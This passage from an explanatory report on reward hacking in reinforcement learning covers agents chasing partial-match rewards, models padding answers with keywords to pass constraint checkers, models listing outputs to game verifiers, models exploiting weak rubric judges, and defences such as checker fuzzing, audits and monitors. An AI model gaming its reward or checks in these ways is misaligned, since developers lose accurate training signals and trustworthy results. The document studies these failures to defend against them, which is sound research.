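|---|---|---|
| None | 0.550 | 100% |
| Full matches only, in the right order | 0.608 | 100% |
| Partial matches too, at half the reward | 0.183 | 73% |
| Partial matches, in any order | 0.051 | 17% |
| Trained reward model | 0.069 | 17% |

A partial match never earned as much as a full one, so the agent should have learned the full route eventually. But half rewards made it learn much more slowly, and in some runs it never succeeded. When the order of steps didn't matter, it kept trying to collect the reward for "walk through the door on the left". That door was close to where it started, but it was locked and the agent had not fetched the key.

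The trained reward model did about as badly as the program that ignored order. Huang and colleagues think this is because any network that outputs a smooth score tends to give some credit to an attempt that matches only part of a sentence.

The results depend on what the agent could do without help. An agent without the bonus for unfamiliar states never succeeded on its own, but succeeded in every run once it was also rewarded for full matches. In the easiest room, agents with language rewards learned faster than those without. These experiments cover one game, and the instructions only supplemented the game's own reward. An agent rewarded only for following instructions would have had no other reward to correct its mistakes.

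### Obeying the constraint and ignoring the request

Programmed checkers can cause a similar problem. The Python functions that Pyatkin and colleagues used as rewards didn't test whether a response answered the request. One prompt asked how much a flower shop should cut its prices to earn the most profit. It also required at least 972 words, several specific keywords and at least six highlighted sections. The trained model wrote the keywords in bold over and over.

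This was an extreme case, but the tendency was general. The researchers removed the constraints from the test prompts and had GPT-4.1 score how well each response answered what was left, and the model scored higher before the training than after it. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of general chat, the model's score fell from 33.5 to 21.3.

Pyatkin and colleagues then added a reward model trained on people's preferences. If V is the reward from the constraint checkers and S is the reward model's score, the combined reward is

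$$F = \begin{cases} V + 1 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S > 7 \\ V - 0.5 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S \le 7 \\ V & \text{if } V \le 0. \end{cases}$$

They chose 7 because it was roughly the reward model's average score. A response now has to satisfy a constraint and be a reasonably good answer to earn the full amount.

| Training | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
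| Constraint checkers only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Constraint checkers and reward model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The addition restored most of the chat score but erased about three quarters of the improvement on IFBench. Some loss is probably unavoidable, since a summary is unlikely to be good if each word has to begin with the next letter of the alphabet.

Language models also exploit checkers that test only the final result. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) gave models examples of trains and asked for a rule that explains which way they go, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". The checker tested only whether the output gave the right direction for every example, and some models listed each train's direction instead of stating a rule. GPT-5 and Olmo 3, which were trained with verifiable rewards, took this shortcut, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, which were trained without them, did not. These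 models differ in other ways too, but the pattern is what one would expect if training with verifiable rewards taught the shortcut.

A programmer can look for such holes before training starts. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes *fuzzing* the checker, or feeding it large numbers of strange or faulty answers to see which ones it accepts. A checker for code might accept a program that prints the expected output without implementing the function. A checker for tool use might ignore the values the model passes to the tool. Fixing the checker's code usually removes a bug like this for good, but flaws in a judge model are harder to remove permanently.

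### Exploiting judges and rubrics

Yang and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 training steps, they had GPT-4o mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which cost 20 times as much, score the model's answers to new medical questions. Both scores rose at first. After about 240 steps, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while GPT-4o mini's kept rising and reached 72%. In a similar experiment on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak.

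The gap alone proves little, since one judge may be stricter than the other. But if the stricter judge always scored lower by the same amount, its scores would still rise as the answers improved.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton described this rise and fall for learned reward models in 2022 and called it over-optimisation. Researchers responded by combining several reward models, averaging their weights, or removing their preference for long answers. A model can also over-optimise rubrics, which were meant to make the reward more explicit.

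Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how many of a model's apparent improvements were false. At regular intervals during training, they asked three stronger models to check the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met. They counted an improvement as false only if all three models rejected it. With GPT-4o mini as the training judge, the share of false improvements rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With GPT-OSS-120B, a more accurate judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%.

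Both judges made the same kinds of mistake. They gave credit for a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part, treated something the answer only implied as if it were stated, or accepted a statement that was only roughly on topic. The weaker judge made these mistakes about seven times as often. The first mistake is much like rewarding an agent for following half of an instruction in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

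A stronger judge doesn't help with what the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues compared a medical model trained with the stronger judge to the model it started from. The three checking models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers were 1.07 points more complete, but 0.85 points less factually accurate and 2.91 points less concise.

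The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, and only 9% to errors or things it should avoid. Longer answers earn more credit for what they contain. Mahmoud and colleagues note that this evidence is correlational. They also used language models instead of people for the final comparison, although a simple bias would not easily explain why the same three models gave two opposite verdicts.

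### Planting an error on purpose

In most experiments, nobody knows in advance which errors a judge will make, so Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added known ones. Their reward was an ordinary judge's score plus a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had an irrelevant feature: certain words, a blessing, praise for itself, or a specific format. They tried each feature on two sets of prompts.

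The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight cases, after 68 to 478 training steps. Training with a bonus for self-praise lowered its score on IFBench, a test of instruction following, from 31.7% to 23.7%, whereas training without a bonus raised it to 33.3%.

The model generally found a bonus sooner if the feature it rewarded already tended to appear in good answers, because training on the real task made that feature more common too. In the two cases where the model never exploited the bonus, the researchers suspect that the feature was too rare for it to discover in time. Sparse reward can make an error in the reward hard to find, just as it makes a task hard to learn, so a short training run that goes well may be weak evidence that a longer one will.

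### How well do judges recognise a followed instruction?

*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 judge models on 842 instructions, including multi-turn conversations and standing orders from a developer. People had checked about seven responses to each instruction against a list of its constraints, and the judges had to rank these responses. It scored their rankings with Kendall's correlation, which is 1 for a perfect order and 0 for guessing.

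The best judge, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 0.609, compared with 0.755 for people who hadn't helped build the test. If there are no ties, this means Gemini ordered about 80% of pairs correctly and people about 88%. Reward models trained specifically to score responses did much worse, with none above 0.2. They had to score each response as a whole, without the list of constraints, which also made the task harder for general models. Newer judges may do better.

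Judges were much better at confirming that a response met a constraint than at noticing that it didn't. Missing violations is the worse weakness because it produces false positives. Judges also did worse when there were more constraints and when the responses came from stronger models. A judge may therefore become less reliable as training improves the policy.

But a mediocre judge can still be useful. QwQ-32B scored only 0.356 on this test, yet *VERIF* used it as the judge and the trained model improved on several independent tests. Training doesn't need a perfect ranking, as long as either the judge's errors don't all favour the same shortcut or training stops before the model finds it.

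### Can false positives help?

AGILE seems to contradict the results from *Montezuma's Revenge*. AGILE's reward model also gave many false positives at first, but Bahdanau and colleagues suspect that these helped the agent learn.

The difference may have arisen because AGILE's false positives didn't last. The reward model kept training on the agent's latest states, so many near misses would have stopped earning rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the reward for walking to the locked door stayed the same throughout. Nobody tested this explanation directly, for example by freezing AGILE's reward model early in training.

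Persistent false positives generally do more harm than false negatives. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) compared deliberately faulty rewards in a setting where a program could calculate the correct reward exactly. Across four faulty rewards, the damage grew 2.3 times as steeply with errors that gave too much reward as with errors that gave too little. An agent that misses a deserved reward can still earn it on another attempt, but an undeserved reward reinforces the wrong behaviour.

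### How well do the defences work?

AGILE's reward model reached 99.5% accuracy by learning from the agent's own attempts. But when Bahdanau and colleagues left too many likely successes among its examples of failure, false positives became more common as training went on. Updating a reward model without knowing which attempts succeeded can therefore make it worse.

Yang and colleagues kept the same judge but randomly removed 30% to 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step, so that no single criterion always counted towards the reward. Late in training, this raised the stronger judge's average score from 50.4% to about 57% on science questions, and from 28.2% to as much as 30.1% on medical ones. Scores still fell after their peak, by 16 to 18 points on science questions instead of 22. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair faulty criteria before training, which would complement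 this method.

Yu and colleagues split the scoring of each answer between a model and a program wherever they could. If a criterion requires a particular time, for example, the model finds the time in the answer and the program compares it with the correct one. The model isn't given the correct time, so it can't copy that time by mistake. A judge model scores only the criteria that no program can check. It isn't given the image, so it can't use it to fill in something the answer omitted. An answer that fails an essential criterion gets no reward, however well it does on the others.

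Removing the program raised the false positive rate on answers with no final conclusion from 11.5% to 15.1%. Letting the model see the correct answers raised the rate to 15.7%. Across 15 tests, models trained with the full method scored an average of 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than models trained with ordinary verifiable rewards. This is a useful improvement, but the full system still accepted 18% of answers written to fool it.

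Asking one judge several times helps a little. In Wen and colleagues' test, a majority vote of five judgements raised the score of one open model, GLM-4.6, from 0.422 to 0.484, and further votes added nothing. Voting can remove random errors, but not a mistake the judge makes every time.

A judge could withhold the reward when it is unsure whether an attempt succeeded. Suppose this cuts the mug judge's false positive rate from 5% to 1% but raises its false negative rate from 3% to 30%. It would then reward 70 of the 100 successes and 99 of the 9,900 failures, so about 41% of rewarded attempts would be real successes instead of 16%. However, the agent would get fewer rewards, and it already gets few. When Xu and colleagues let their model answer "unsure" about a robot's attempts, the robot learned faster than without that option. But abstaining does not help when the judge is confidently wrong,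 and training will push the agent towards those cases.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that shows when to stop training and doesn't require a second judge. They showed the model the rubric, had it write answers, and measured how likely it would have been to write the same answers without seeing the rubric. This likelihood rose while the model was really improving. It peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the stronger judges' scores, while the training judge's score kept rising almost to the end. Stopping at that point limits the damage, but the model also stops learning.

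People can't judge every episode, but they can audit a sample. At three to five seconds each, 1,000 judgements take about an hour, enough to check 100 rewarded episodes at each of ten points in a GridLU training run. This would quickly reveal a reward that is wrong most of the time, but it would be much less likely to reveal an error that affects one instruction, because 1,000 episodes spread over 990 instructions is about one each.

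Audits can also correct training. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes a method that adjusts the policy's updates using correct labels for some of its responses. In simple problems where each attempt is a single choice, the method reduced reward hacking and increased the number of correct responses.

Comparing answers across training can reveal reward exploitation that is hard to see at any single step. Wang and colleagues gave a language-model agent the training logs from their six exploited runs, without telling it which features earned a bonus. The agent compared early answers with late ones, looked for increasingly common habits, and examined the highest-scoring answers. It located the start of the exploitation to within 16 training steps in five runs and to within 82 in the sixth. Simpler monitors that examined one step at a time missed the exploitation in three of the six runs.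 Such monitors can fail because an answer that praises itself may look harmless until a comparison with earlier answers shows that the model has started doing it everywhere.
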